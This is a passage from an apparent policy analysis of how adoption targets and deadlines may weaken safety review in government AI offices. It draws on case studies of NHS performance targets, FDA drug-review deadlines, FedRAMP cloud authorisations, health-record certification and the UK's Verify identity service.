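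Courts work roughly like this, with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and so do cabinets in which one minister speaks for industry and another for the environment. But an advocate who finds evidence for the other side has no reason to share it. This is a serious problem for an AI office because the people who build a tool are often the first to see it fail. Tirole warns that such concealment can leave the status quo in place too often. He also assumes that somebody weighs the evidence properly at the end, but under M-25-21 that person may be the division head who wants the tool, so one of the advocates would also be the judge. Australia pairs a Chief AI Officer with an accountable official, which looks closer to the model, but the accountable official isn't there to argue against a tool, and the scheme has no clear judge.

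The order of the arguments also matters. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) considers what happens if one advocate finishes before the other starts, as when a spending ministry proposes a budget and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. The decision-maker can adjust the second advocate's reward to what the first one found, which makes the search cheaper. But the decision takes longer, or rests on less evidence if time is short. A safety gate usually follows this order, because the reviewer responds to a proposal the promoter has already made. If the promoter uses up most of the time, a target for days to deployment will mainly reduce the time left for the reviewer.

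If Dewatripont and Tirole are right, agencies with a separate reviewer who gains from objecting should find more problems before launch than agencies that rely on one official, and their files should contain serious evidence on both sides. If concealment is the bigger problem, staff should keep finding faults after launch that the builders already knew about, and pilots should drag on because neither side can win.

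### What targets did in English health care

Officials might not behave as these models assume. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Bevan and Hood examined what happened when England's National Health Service (NHS) came under strong targets. From 2001 the government published annual ratings of NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and other services. Each trust received between zero and three stars (Bevan and Hood, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, 2006). The rating covered about fifty kinds of target but depended most on a few key ones. Managers whose trusts did badly risked public shaming and dismissal.

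Reported performance improved a great deal. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004, although more people were using the service. Government auditors also found evidence that patients were more satisfied. In March 2003, almost nobody on the English waiting list for planned hospital admission had waited over a year, compared with 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. The gap is large, although those health services may have differed in other ways too.

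The record of the ambulance services suggests that attaching consequences to a target matters more than having one. From 1996 the services had a target of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. The target became a key part of their star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent. Most published figures for AI uptake resemble the ambulance target before the star ratings, because nobody is likely to lose a job over them. If officials react as ambulance managers did, those figures will do little good or harm until they carry consequences.

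Some of the improvement was false. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Services also disagreed about which emergency calls were life-threatening, with some putting fewer than 10 per cent in that category and others more than 50 per cent. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96 per cent of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed reported this. In 2002, auditors spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

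Other responses changed the care itself. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which may have delayed help for other people. One major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the targets did not cover. Twenty-five patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. This is a clear example of the multitask problem, because the hospital shifted effort to the measured work from work that the targets left out.

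Publishing death rates may have caused the opposite error. Bevan and Hood report anecdotal evidence that surgeons became reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, even though these patients stood to gain most. One extra death could badly damage a surgeon's figures for the year, so surgeons had the same reason for caution as the nervous office.

Bevan and Hood couldn't say how much of the overall improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data. The studies they cite found gaming in 7 to 33 per cent of organisations. The writer Nicholas Timmins, whom LSE quotes, later concluded that the regime had worked and that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". Even if he is right, AI offices should be careful about copying it, because a shorter wait is good for a patient in itself, while one more user of an AI tool may not benefit anyone.

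An agency could easily game safety review by reclassifying a high-impact tool as lower-impact, much as ambulance services chose which calls to count as life-threatening. In Canada, an auditor could check for such gaming by seeing whether departments' risk scores bunch just below the boundary between two approval tiers.

### Why review might hold up anyway

Many officials would test a tool properly without any reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a fixed salary depends on this, because it assumes that people will do some work without extra pay and will divide it as their employer wishes. Bevan and Hood call the most conscientious providers "saints". Their example is St George's, an NHS trust that twice drew attention to failures in its own heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work on its own initiative. Yet they also fear that honest staff learn that honesty puts them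 at a disadvantage when others do better by gaming. If professional norms are strong enough, the quality of review should vary with the reviewers' training and hardly at all with the office's uptake score. Because norms may take years to wear down, a study of a target's first year could underestimate the harm to review.

Officials also have reputations to protect. An office that puts a dangerous tool into service may lose public confidence, and its head may miss out on her next job. This should make her careful about sudden failures that journalists can easily trace, such as a public chatbot giving harmful advice. Concern for reputation will do less to protect people whose valid claims are sent to a slow queue by a claims-sorting tool, because each of them sees only a delay and the official may have moved on before anyone adds up the cases. If reputation is what protects safety, review is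 likely to be thorough for public-facing tools and thinner for back-office tools with the same risk rating. Approvals are also likely to fall after a scandal, even for unrelated tools, including good ones.

Repeated scrutiny could make testing, the neglected task, easier to measure. If auditors can judge testing as well as count users, the government can reward both. The Australian auditors took a step towards this when they counted missing risk assessments at IP Australia. But auditors can count assessments more easily than they can judge them, so officials may neglect tests to finish forms. Bevan and Hood therefore favour random visits and face-to-face questioning alongside audits of the data. They cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors rarely complete a visit without a useful tip-off from staff. If scrutiny works, agencies that expect unannounced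 visits should test better all year round. A burst of paperwork before a scheduled audit would suggest that it is not working.

The most hopeful reply is that promotion and assurance don't compete. People trust and use tools that work, so an office that wants lasting uptake should want good testing. In the multitask model, if doing more of one job makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and rewarding uptake increases effort on both. Some staff at the US Office of Personnel Management held back from using AI tools because they doubted the tools' accuracy, which gives the argument some support but doesn't show that they would use a tool more if the agency tested it better.

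The argument also holds only if users can recognise a safe tool and reject an unsafe one. Tirole distinguishes goods that buyers can judge in advance from goods they can judge only by using them. For the second kind, quality depends on the supplier's concern for its reputation, and strong rewards for cutting costs weaken the supplier's incentive to provide quality. Most AI tools are of the second kind, and caseworkers may not be able to judge the claims sorter even by using it, because they see a shorter queue while the errors fall on claimants, who cannot choose another sorter.

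Users' trust is a better safeguard for office assistants, which staff can stop using when the output disappoints them, than for tools that make or shape decisions about other people. It also works better if the target counts people still using a tool after a year, because they get a licence or first log in before anyone knows whether the tool is reliable. If adoption depends on trust, thoroughly tested tools should keep more of their users, and uptake should drop after a publicised failure. If well-tested and badly tested tools spread equally fast, an adoption target gives an office no reason to test.

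## What did deadlines do to drug safety review?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, is the best-studied case of a safety reviewer working to a speed target. Its reviewers have had deadlines since the early 1990s. Researchers can follow a drug for years after approval to see whether it proved dangerous, but they have no comparable record for government AI tools.

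### Fees in exchange for a clock

From the 1970s to the 1990s, the FDA's critics complained more about slow approvals than about refusals. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was meant to speed up the process. Drug companies would pay a fee with each application, which the FDA would spend on staff, and in return the FDA would decide most applications by a fixed date. The fee rose from $100,000 in 1993 to almost $2.4 million in 2016, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a guide for emergency physicians to the approval process.

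*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes the FDA's deadlines for reviewing drugs. The review period starts when a company submits its application. The FDA has six months for a priority drug, meaning one that has no satisfactory alternative or significantly improves on existing drugs. For other drugs it had twelve months at first, then ten after 1997. It has to meet these deadlines for nine applications in ten, and it can meet them by either approving or refusing the drug.

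No law obliges the FDA to meet its review deadlines, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* points out. But missing them could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees, which pay its staff. Once a drug misses its deadline, it can no longer count towards the yearly target of reviewing nine in ten on time, so reviewers have much less reason to hurry.

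Review became a lot faster. According to KFF Health News, the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The physicians' guide gives medians of 29 months in 1987 and 17 months within two years of the act. The share of new drugs that went on sale first in the United States rose from 2 or 3 per cent in the 1980s to 60 per cent by 1998. The proportion of drugs that the FDA eventually approved also rose, from 60 to 80 per cent, which could mean laxer review or better applications.

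Some of the speed must have come from the money. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. A government that gave its AI reviewers a deadline but no extra staff would be copying only part of this arrangement.

### Approvals just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published an influential study, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The deadline drugs had up to five times the rate of later safety withdrawals and serious new warnings, according to *News Briefs*, a digest for clinicians. These drugs included the painkillers Vioxx and Bextra, the diabetes drug Rezulin and the cholesterol drug Baycol, all of which later left the market.

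FDA officials Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple challenged the result in the same journal that summer. Carpenter and his co-authors published corrected estimates and stood by their conclusion. Companies withdraw so few drugs for safety reasons that reclassifying two or three can change an estimate like this substantially, so settling the dispute required more data.

In a 2012 study, Carpenter and three other political scientists first asked whether deadlines had changed when the FDA approves drugs. They took 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated, for each month of review, how likely the FDA was to approve a drug still waiting for a decision. For priority drugs reviewed under a deadline, the approval rate in the sixth month was about eight times the rate in the fourth and twelve times the rate in the eighth. There was no such peak before the deadlines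 were introduced. For standard drugs, the peak came in month twelve when the deadline was twelve months, and in month ten after the deadline became ten months. The month-ten peak was not statistically distinguishable from the rates in the two months after it. Still, it's hard to see why the peak would move with the deadline unless the deadline was causing it.

Carpenter and colleagues then compared the safety of drugs approved in the two months before the deadline with that of the rest, using 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They adjusted for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and priority, and the company's experience. The deadline drugs had 6.92 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning. If companies withdrew 2 per cent of comparable drugs, the first ratio would mean they withdrew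 about 12 per cent of the deadline drugs. But that ratio is very imprecise, and going by its standard error, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 30.

The mistakes made in those last weeks may be in the drug's label, which tells doctors about doses and dangers, rather than in the decision to approve it. Reviewers settle the label at the end of the process. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to debate applications and consult outside advisers, and inspectors feared that deadlines led the agency to rush its labels. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before a committee of outside experts than drugs reviewed before the deadlines existed. On this account, part of the harm comes from drugs that deserved approval but reached doctors with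 poor instructions. An AI office could make the same mistake by approving a claims sorter without telling caseworkers which kinds of claim it handles badly.

Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so they pile up at the deadline and would have caused trouble whenever the FDA approved them. If so, the drugs that missed the deadline should have done worst, but in the 2008 study they did better than the ones that just met it. That result weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a late drug may be safer as a result of the extra months its maker spent answering reviewers' questions. The 2012 study matched deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times and still found more safety problems among the deadline drugs, though matching can only account for differences that researchers can see.

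The best evidence for the effect is that other researchers found it too. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of almost twelve years. About a third had at least one safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety communication. Approvals near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of such events (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). This effect is smaller than in Carpenter's work but better measured, because it rests on 123 events, only three of which were withdrawals.

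Downing and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events, so a fast review was not in itself a bad sign. The FDA can presumably finish quickly when the evidence is clear, and problems seem to arise when reviewers still have doubts at the deadline.

Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) reached a conclusion more favourable to the FDA in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*. Two of the officials who had answered the 2008 study co-wrote the paper. Drugs with priority review or a boxed warning at approval more often had serious problems later, but other easily counted information from the review generally didn't predict them. The researchers infer that reviewers might not be able to avoid these problems with the data they have. That may be right for many drugs, since a trial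 of a few thousand people can miss a rare side effect however long anyone studies the results. It is less convincing as a defence of deadlines, because easily counted information doesn't readily show how carefully reviewers argued over a label.

### Rushing when no rule requires it

The FDA's review deadlines come with a financial penalty that most AI offices don't face. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found a rush where there was no formal deadline, which is closer to the AI offices' position. The paper covers more than 8,000 approvals, mostly from 1980 onwards, from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15 per cent of American approvals and 21 per cent of those elsewhere, compared with about 8 per cent if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month, in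 the week before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries. Cohen, Gurun and Li know of no agency with a December quota, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September.

The researchers think reviewers rush to clear pending applications before the year ends. Drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs, although the American estimate falls just short of conventional statistical significance after controlling for disease and year. In the United States, each December drug had about 10 per cent more reported adverse effects when December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher.

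Cohen and colleagues also tested other explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to time their applications to fall due in the busiest month. Popular drugs collect more reports because more people take them, so the team controlled for the size of the American market, and the result held. They roughly estimate that rushed review causes 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the EU. That range is only an illustration, because some of the reported deaths may have had other causes.

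Reviewers could also meet their deadlines by refusing drugs, and Cohen and colleagues suggest why they tend not to. Agencies publicise how many drugs they approve, and the FDA cites the number when it asks Congress for money. Companies and patients protest against refusals, while nobody sees the harm that a refused drug would have done. Cohen and colleagues can't test this explanation directly because they have no dates for refusals. If they are right, an informal count of approvals can bias reviewers even when their official target favours neither approval nor refusal. England's ambulance services are some evidence against this, since they largely ignored their response target until it carried consequences.

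The paper proposes that a regulator either cap each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous eleven months or hold year-end approvals for a second look in January. An AI office could copy the January review with little effort by rechecking whatever its officials signed in the week before a deadline.

### The lives that faster review saved

None of this shows that the user-fee act did more harm than good, because sick people also die waiting for drugs. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access under the act saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. Philipson and Sun valued the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

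The safety figure is a maximum only in that it includes all the harm from the withdrawn drugs, as if without the act a slower FDA would have kept every one of them off the market. It could still be too low, because it measures that harm from reports that patients, doctors and companies sent to the FDA, and many side effects go unreported. For Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, the method gives 1,349 deaths. David Graham, a drug safety officer at the FDA, and his colleagues instead compared Californian patients on Vioxx with patients on similar painkillers. In 2005 they estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 heart attacks nationally. With 44 per cent of them fatal, that would be roughly 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. Philipson and colleagues count sixteen years of life lost for each death, so even the lower figure exceeds 600,000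 life-years, about twice their highest estimate of the life-years saved by faster review.

So one drug could reverse the result, but only if it was approved because of the deadline. Nobody knows whether a longer review would have prevented Vioxx's approval. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, also rejected Graham's numbers, saying they came from a mathematical model and were not real deaths.

Deadlines can make some approvals more dangerous and still save lives overall. Suppose faster review gets a hundred drugs to patients a year early and each saves 1,000 life-years, for a total of 100,000. Forty of the drugs are approved just before the deadline, and the rush raises their chance of withdrawal from 1 to 6 per cent, which adds two bad drugs on average. If each bad drug causes the loss of 10,000 life-years, the public still gains 80,000 overall. Carpenter would find a large deadline effect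 here, and Philipson would find a large net gain. But if one of the two bad drugs is as harmful as Vioxx and causes the loss of 600,000 life-years, the public would have been better off with the FDA's older, slower review.

The public might also have had most of the benefit of faster decisions without the loss in safety. More reviewers would have sped up decisions even with looser deadlines, and letting them take another month over doubtful drugs would have delayed only a few. Because the fees and the deadlines were introduced together, the studies can't separate their effects.

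### Should drug safety have left the office that approves drugs?

Vioxx also led to an argument about who should monitor a drug once it is on sale. In 2004 the FDA's drug centre contained both the Office of New Drugs, which decided on approvals, and a smaller Office of Drug Safety, which tracked side effects and gave advice. If a drug turned out to be dangerous, the people who had approved it held most of the power to act, and acting could mean admitting a mistake. That November, Graham told a Senate committee that the FDA as then organised could not protect the country from another Vioxx.

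Senators Charles Grassley and Christopher Dodd proposed a new FDA centre for drugs already on the market, whose head would report directly to the commissioner. This would have been functional separation within the agency. Critics argued that evidence about a drug builds up over its whole life, and that the people who reviewed its trials know the drug best. A centre that dealt only with harm might also be too quick to remove drugs that help most of the people who take them.

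*The Future of Drug Safety* (2006), a report by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, found that the drug centre was short of resources and that relations between the two offices were poor. It recommended putting a safety specialist on the review team for each new drug and giving the two offices joint authority over safety decisions after approval, but it didn't recommend moving safety monitoring out of the centre.

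The safety office became the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology but stayed in the drug centre. Congress strengthened the FDA's powers instead. A 2007 law let the agency order companies to change their labels and to run safety studies after approval, and required it to build a system that searches health records for signs of harm. The FDA could then rely less on persuading companies, whichever of its offices had found the problem.

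The diabetes drug Avandia shows why the choice was hard. FDA staff disagreed for years about whether it caused heart attacks and whether it should stay on sale. In 2010 the agency kept it on the market but severely restricted its use. It removed most of the restrictions in 2013, after a re-examination of a large trial failed to confirm the danger. A separate safety centre might have withdrawn Avandia, which would have looked like a mistake three years later. It might also have acted sooner on Vioxx and saved thousands of people. Joint authority is a reasonable compromise if the safety staff can hold up a decision. The independent reviewer under M-25-21 can only comment, which is much less power than the Institute wanted the FDA's safety office to have.

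### A clock of one or two months

In 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, created the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. The FDA promised holders a decision within one or two months of filing, a far shorter deadline than before. HHS's *FDA Awards First-Ever National Priority Vouchers to Nine Sponsors* (2025) announced the first awards on 16 October. When the FDA named six more, it said that companies could qualify by making a drug more affordable or manufacturing it in the United States. Neither makes a drug easier to review, though both may be worthwhile aims.

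Formally, the power to approve drugs stayed where it was. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* describes review teams that make independent recommendations, a council that discusses them, and a product centre that keeps the final decision. But Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman, complained that the programme was "shrouded in secrecy", according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*. CSPI (2026), a consumer group, and its co-signatories wrote to the FDA to object to political selection and to a timeline that they thought endangered patients. RAPS's *DIA* reports that Peter Stein, a former head of the Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers."

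A very quick decision can still be reasonable. Hernexeos, a lung cancer drug, was the second drug approved under the programme. The FDA reported that tumours shrank substantially in 76 per cent of previously untreated patients, compared with 30 to 45 per cent under standard care. Reviewers may not need ten months to see a benefit of that size, though they could need longer to find a rare harm.

The FDA had awarded 22 vouchers by November 2026 but none since Makary left in May, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). The health department maintains that the pilot is continuing, but the agency has quietly shelved it, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026). It is too early to judge the drugs themselves, since the median time from approval to a first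 safety event was 4.2 years in Downing's study. With so few drugs, even a doubled risk would be hard to detect.

### How far the comparison reaches

An FDA reviewer who refuses a drug on the last day has still met the deadline. An AI office scored on adoption gets no credit for a prompt refusal, so its target directly encourages approval, whereas the FDA's deadline does so only through publicity and politics. The drug studies may therefore understate the danger for AI offices. But few AI offices stand to lose tens of millions of dollars for missing a target, so the pressure to approve may be weaker.

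Drug review has protections that AI review mostly lacks. By law, a company can't sell a new drug until it has shown that the drug is safe and effective, and it usually spends five to ten years on human trials before the FDA's review period starts. A rushed FDA reviewer may misread the evidence from those trials, but an agency rushing to launch a claims sorter can cut the testing itself. FDA reviewers also judge applications from outside companies and have no use for the drugs, whereas the division head who approves a claims sorter wants it for her own work.

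Other differences favour AI. An agency can switch off a sorter in an afternoon and reopen the claims it mishandled, but nobody can undo a fatal heart attack caused by a drug. Many office tools also carry so little risk that a short review is enough.

Auditors would need little more than a list of dates to look for the FDA's pattern in AI offices. They would check whether officials sign far more approvals in the weeks before a deadline, and whether those tools later need more corrections than tools approved at other times. They should also collect the dates of refusals, which Cohen and colleagues didn't have, because a rush that produced as many refusals as approvals would suggest overwork more than a bias towards approval.

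## What did earlier government IT drives do to their safety checks?

Government technology offices resemble AI offices more closely than the FDA does, because they often want the systems that someone has to check. The US government has run two big IT drives, one to move its agencies to cloud computing and one to get doctors and hospitals to keep electronic records. Britain ran a smaller one for Verify, a service that let people prove their identity online. The American drives show what can happen to checks on security and patient safety, while Verify is mainly an example of a target that stayed in place despite the evidence against it.

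### Cloud First and its security check

Cloud computing lets an organisation rent software and computing power over the internet instead of running them in its own data centre. In December 2010 Vivek Kundra, the US government's chief information officer, made it the default for new systems under a policy called Cloud First. Kundra's *25 Point Implementation Plan to Reform Federal Information Technology Management* (2010) gave each agency three months to pick three services it "must move", twelve months to move one of them and eighteen to move the other two. Every migration plan had to include "adoption targets".

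Agencies met the early deadlines of Cloud First, a US policy of moving government services to the cloud. *Information Technology Reform* (2012), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), covered seven agencies. All seven named three services to move by February 2011, and FEDweek reports that all had moved at least one by December. But the auditors thought the agencies had planned too little, and the common difficulties they listed included meeting federal security requirements and certifying vendors, according to the Benton Institute's *Information Technology Reform*. The Office of Management and Budget, which had set the deadlines, declared the shift to Cloud First complete and stood by its account when GAO disagreed.

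Kundra wanted agencies to use the cloud only where a secure option existed. He proposed to "approve once and use often" so that each agency would not have to repeat the security review. This led to the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which OMB set up in 2011 and placed in GSA, the agency behind the USAi platform. GSA also arranges the contracts through which agencies buy shared cloud services, so it both promotes the cloud and runs the program that checks its security.

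As GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) describes FedRAMP, an outside assessor tested a company's cloud service and wrote a report. Then either a board of the chief information officers of GSA and the defence and homeland security departments could give provisional approval, or an agency that wanted the service could review and authorise it, after which FedRAMP's office checked the file. OMB told agencies to use FedRAMP for all their cloud services by June 2014, apart from some private systems on federal premises.

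Five years after that deadline, the auditors found that FedRAMP authorisations at the 24 biggest agencies had risen from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019. Almost half of those agencies said the programme had made their data more secure, but fifteen of the 24 admitted using cloud services that had never been through it. One agency had 90 such services, and the other fourteen had 157 between them. OMB tracked the use of authorised services but collected no figures on the rest.

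An authorisation also did not mean that an agency had done its part well. The auditors examined ten systems at four agencies and found that nine of the ten security plans did not fully describe how the agency had implemented its controls.

Policy did shift towards security. Cloud Smart, the strategy that replaced Cloud First, has security, procurement and workforce as its three pillars, according to the Federal CIO Council's *From Cloud First to Cloud Smart*. Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in 2022. By the time of GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), the number of agencies that reported using unauthorised services had fallen to nine.

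### How Microsoft's government cloud got through

In 2026 ProPublica published an investigation of a FedRAMP decision on Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a set of Microsoft services for sensitive government data. The investigation drew on internal records and interviews with seven current and former officials and contractors. The Justice Department did its own review of GCC High, approved it in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. The file reached FedRAMP that April.

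FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. Microsoft said this was too hard to do for every service, so the reviewers suggested starting with email. The review never moved on to other services. In October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again.

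The Justice Department sided with Microsoft. At a meeting that December, its chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, who had approved GCC High, criticised FedRAMP's work. She was in much the same position as the division head with the claims sorter. She had won praise for modernising the department's technology, and she would be blamed if hackers got into a product that FedRAMP had refused.

A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a new team. The team finished reviewing only two of the many services in GCC High and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture." FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. The team reasoned that a refusal would disrupt the agencies already using it.

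Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation and that GCC High meets federal requirements. Its representative in the talks said there was no standard for the diagrams, but the reviewers say they gave the company a template. ProPublica doesn't report a breach of GCC High. Justice officials learned in 2025, from an earlier ProPublica story, that Microsoft had used engineers in China to maintain GCC High, against the department's rules. Microsoft says it had told the department about foreign engineers before 2020, though not in its written security plan, and it has since stopped the practice.

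FedRAMP's review of Microsoft's GCC High took almost five years, so a deadline does not explain the decision to approve it. FedRAMP's rules let agencies use the product during the review, so refusing it became more disruptive the longer the review lasted. Microsoft could also point to the Justice Department's approval when selling GCC High to other customers.

Installing a product changes the decision about whether to use it. Suppose that choosing a rival product costs an agency 2 units before it installs anything and 10 afterwards. If the expected damage from the product's security flaws is 6 units, the agency should refuse the product beforehand but keep it once it is installed. The number of agencies doesn't affect this comparison, because twenty agencies face twenty times both the expected damage and the cost of switching. FedRAMP therefore had a reasonable case for letting existing users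 keep GCC High for a while, but a much weaker case for an authorisation that also encouraged new agencies to buy it.

### From more than a year to five weeks

By 2024 the average authorisation took over a year. In March 2025 FedRAMP announced a faster process called 20x, which automates much of the checking. According to FedScoop, services will eventually not need an agency sponsor under 20x. That August GSA estimated that the wait had fallen to about five weeks. FedRAMP had also passed GSA's goal of 100 authorisations, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). Only approvals count towards that goal, whereas the FDA can meet its deadlines by promptly refusing an application.

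FedRAMP's record year is weak evidence about the effect of 20x itself. MeriTalk reports that FedRAMP had made 114 authorisations by July, compared with 49 in the whole previous fiscal year, but GSA (2025) mentioned only four services that had come through the 20x pilot. In its July update, FedRAMP (2025) counted 118 authorisations for the year so far and 69 new applications under the older process, so staff were evidently clearing a backlog, and some of those approvals may have been overdue.

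Former staff worry that FedRAMP has less capacity to find problems. ProPublica reports that it has about two dozen employees left and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. ProPublica's sources call the programme little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replies that it has strengthened oversight, but it also describes a smaller role for FedRAMP than before. A 2024 White House memo called for an expert programme that could test companies' security claims itself. GSA now says that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure that agencies have the information to decide. Many agencies lack the staff to use that information well.

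The change matters for AI because agencies rent most new AI tools as cloud services. In August 2025 GSA moved AI services up FedRAMP's queue to speed up AI adoption, and it called authorising services "in record time" the programme's top priority. An authorisation covers a service's security, but not errors such as a claims sorter sending valid claims to the wrong queue.

The faster process could still prove better, since automated tests may catch faults that lengthy documents hide, but it is too new to judge. FedRAMP (2026) received just fourteen qualifying submissions in its second pilot, which ended in March, and opened 20x widely only with new rules later that year, as FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* reports. A fair test would compare how often serious flaws are found in services that went through each process.

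### Paying doctors and hospitals to go digital

The US government promoted electronic health records with money instead of deadlines. Under a 2009 law, it paid doctors and hospitals for "meaningful use" of the records, aiming for all Americans to benefit from them by 2014. To qualify, doctors and hospitals had to use a product certified against criteria from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department. Private bodies tested the products.

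ONC had a dual mandate. On its website, it describes its role as "catalyzing the adoption" of health technology. In 2013, its Office of Provider Adoption Support and its Office of Certification reported to the same deputy, according to an archived list of ONC offices.

ONC's *Passing the Baton* reports that 97 per cent of hospitals and almost 80 per cent of providers who treat outpatients now have certified records. Certification is voluntary for developers, but their customers could not claim the payments without a certified system.

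Certification of electronic health records did little to check their safety. It mainly serves to make systems exchange data in compatible ways. The FDA had the authority to regulate these records as it regulates medical devices, but it chose not to. The government therefore paid for rapid adoption before it had a proper safety check. In the cloud drive, it built a security check but had trouble enforcing it.

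ONC itself asked the Institute of Medicine to examine whether health IT was safe for patients. The institute gave its answer in 2011, published in *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2012). It found that computerised prescribing and bar codes had made medication safer, and that staying with paper also put patients at risk. Some studies found no effect on safety. Others reported harm, including wrong doses and fatal illnesses that doctors failed to detect. A doctor choosing from a drop-down menu, for example, might pick penicillamine, a different drug, when she meant penicillin.

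Nobody could say how common such harm was. Some software contracts stopped hospitals from sharing details of faults, or freed the vendor from responsibility for them. No central body collected reports. The Institute cites research that found adverse events of all kinds in a third of hospital admissions, while hospitals' own reporting systems caught only 1 per cent of them. At those rates, a hospital with 10,000 admissions a year would have at least 3,300 adverse events and might record 33.

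The Institute also described a reason for silence unrelated to contracts. After a hospital has spent a lot of money and time on a records system, its managers may not want to hear that the system is flawed, and staff may fear that a report will look like an attack on the people who chose it. AI offices should expect the same reluctance, particularly after a large and well-publicised purchase.

Its main remedy was a new independent federal body to investigate deaths, injuries and unsafe conditions, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other accidents and makes recommendations but can't punish anyone. One committee member wanted to go further and immediately regulate health records as medical devices in the strictest class.

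This proposal is an imperfect precedent for taking safety away from an office that promotes adoption, because the Institute of Medicine committee did not object to ONC's promotional role. It passed over ONC because ONC had no formal authority in the area and might lack the clinical and operational expertise. It rejected the FDA partly because investigation would conflict with the FDA's work as an overseer, since people report mistakes more freely to someone who can't penalise them. The committee was separating learning from enforcement, which an AI office might need to do even if it had no adoption target.

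The government didn't create the new body, and HealthLeaders noted some years later that hospitals still had no such team to call on. Instead, ONC gained safety duties. Its 2014 reorganisation included an Office of Clinical Quality and Safety (Federal Register, 2014). A 2016 rule gave ONC more power to review the safety and reliability of certified systems, according to Nextgov's *ONC gets new authority over health IT certification* (2016). The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes an ONC that still does both jobs but keeps its policy programmes and its certification work in separate offices under one head, which is a mild form of functional separation.

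### A target that outlived the evidence

Verify was meant to be the standard way for people in Britain to prove who they were when they claimed benefits or tax refunds online. The Government Digital Service (GDS), then part of the Cabinet Office, wrote the framework for checking identity, built the platform and forecast that 25 million people would use it by 2020. Companies such as Barclays and the Post Office did the identity checks for a fee. By February 2019, 3.6 million people had signed up, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019).

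Verify was already behind its forecast in 2016, with 660,000 users against an expected 1.4 million. GDS then revised its forecast of how user numbers would grow but kept the same final target.

| Users, in millions | April 2017 | April 2018 | April 2019 | April 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast made in October 2015 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 21.1 | 25.0 |
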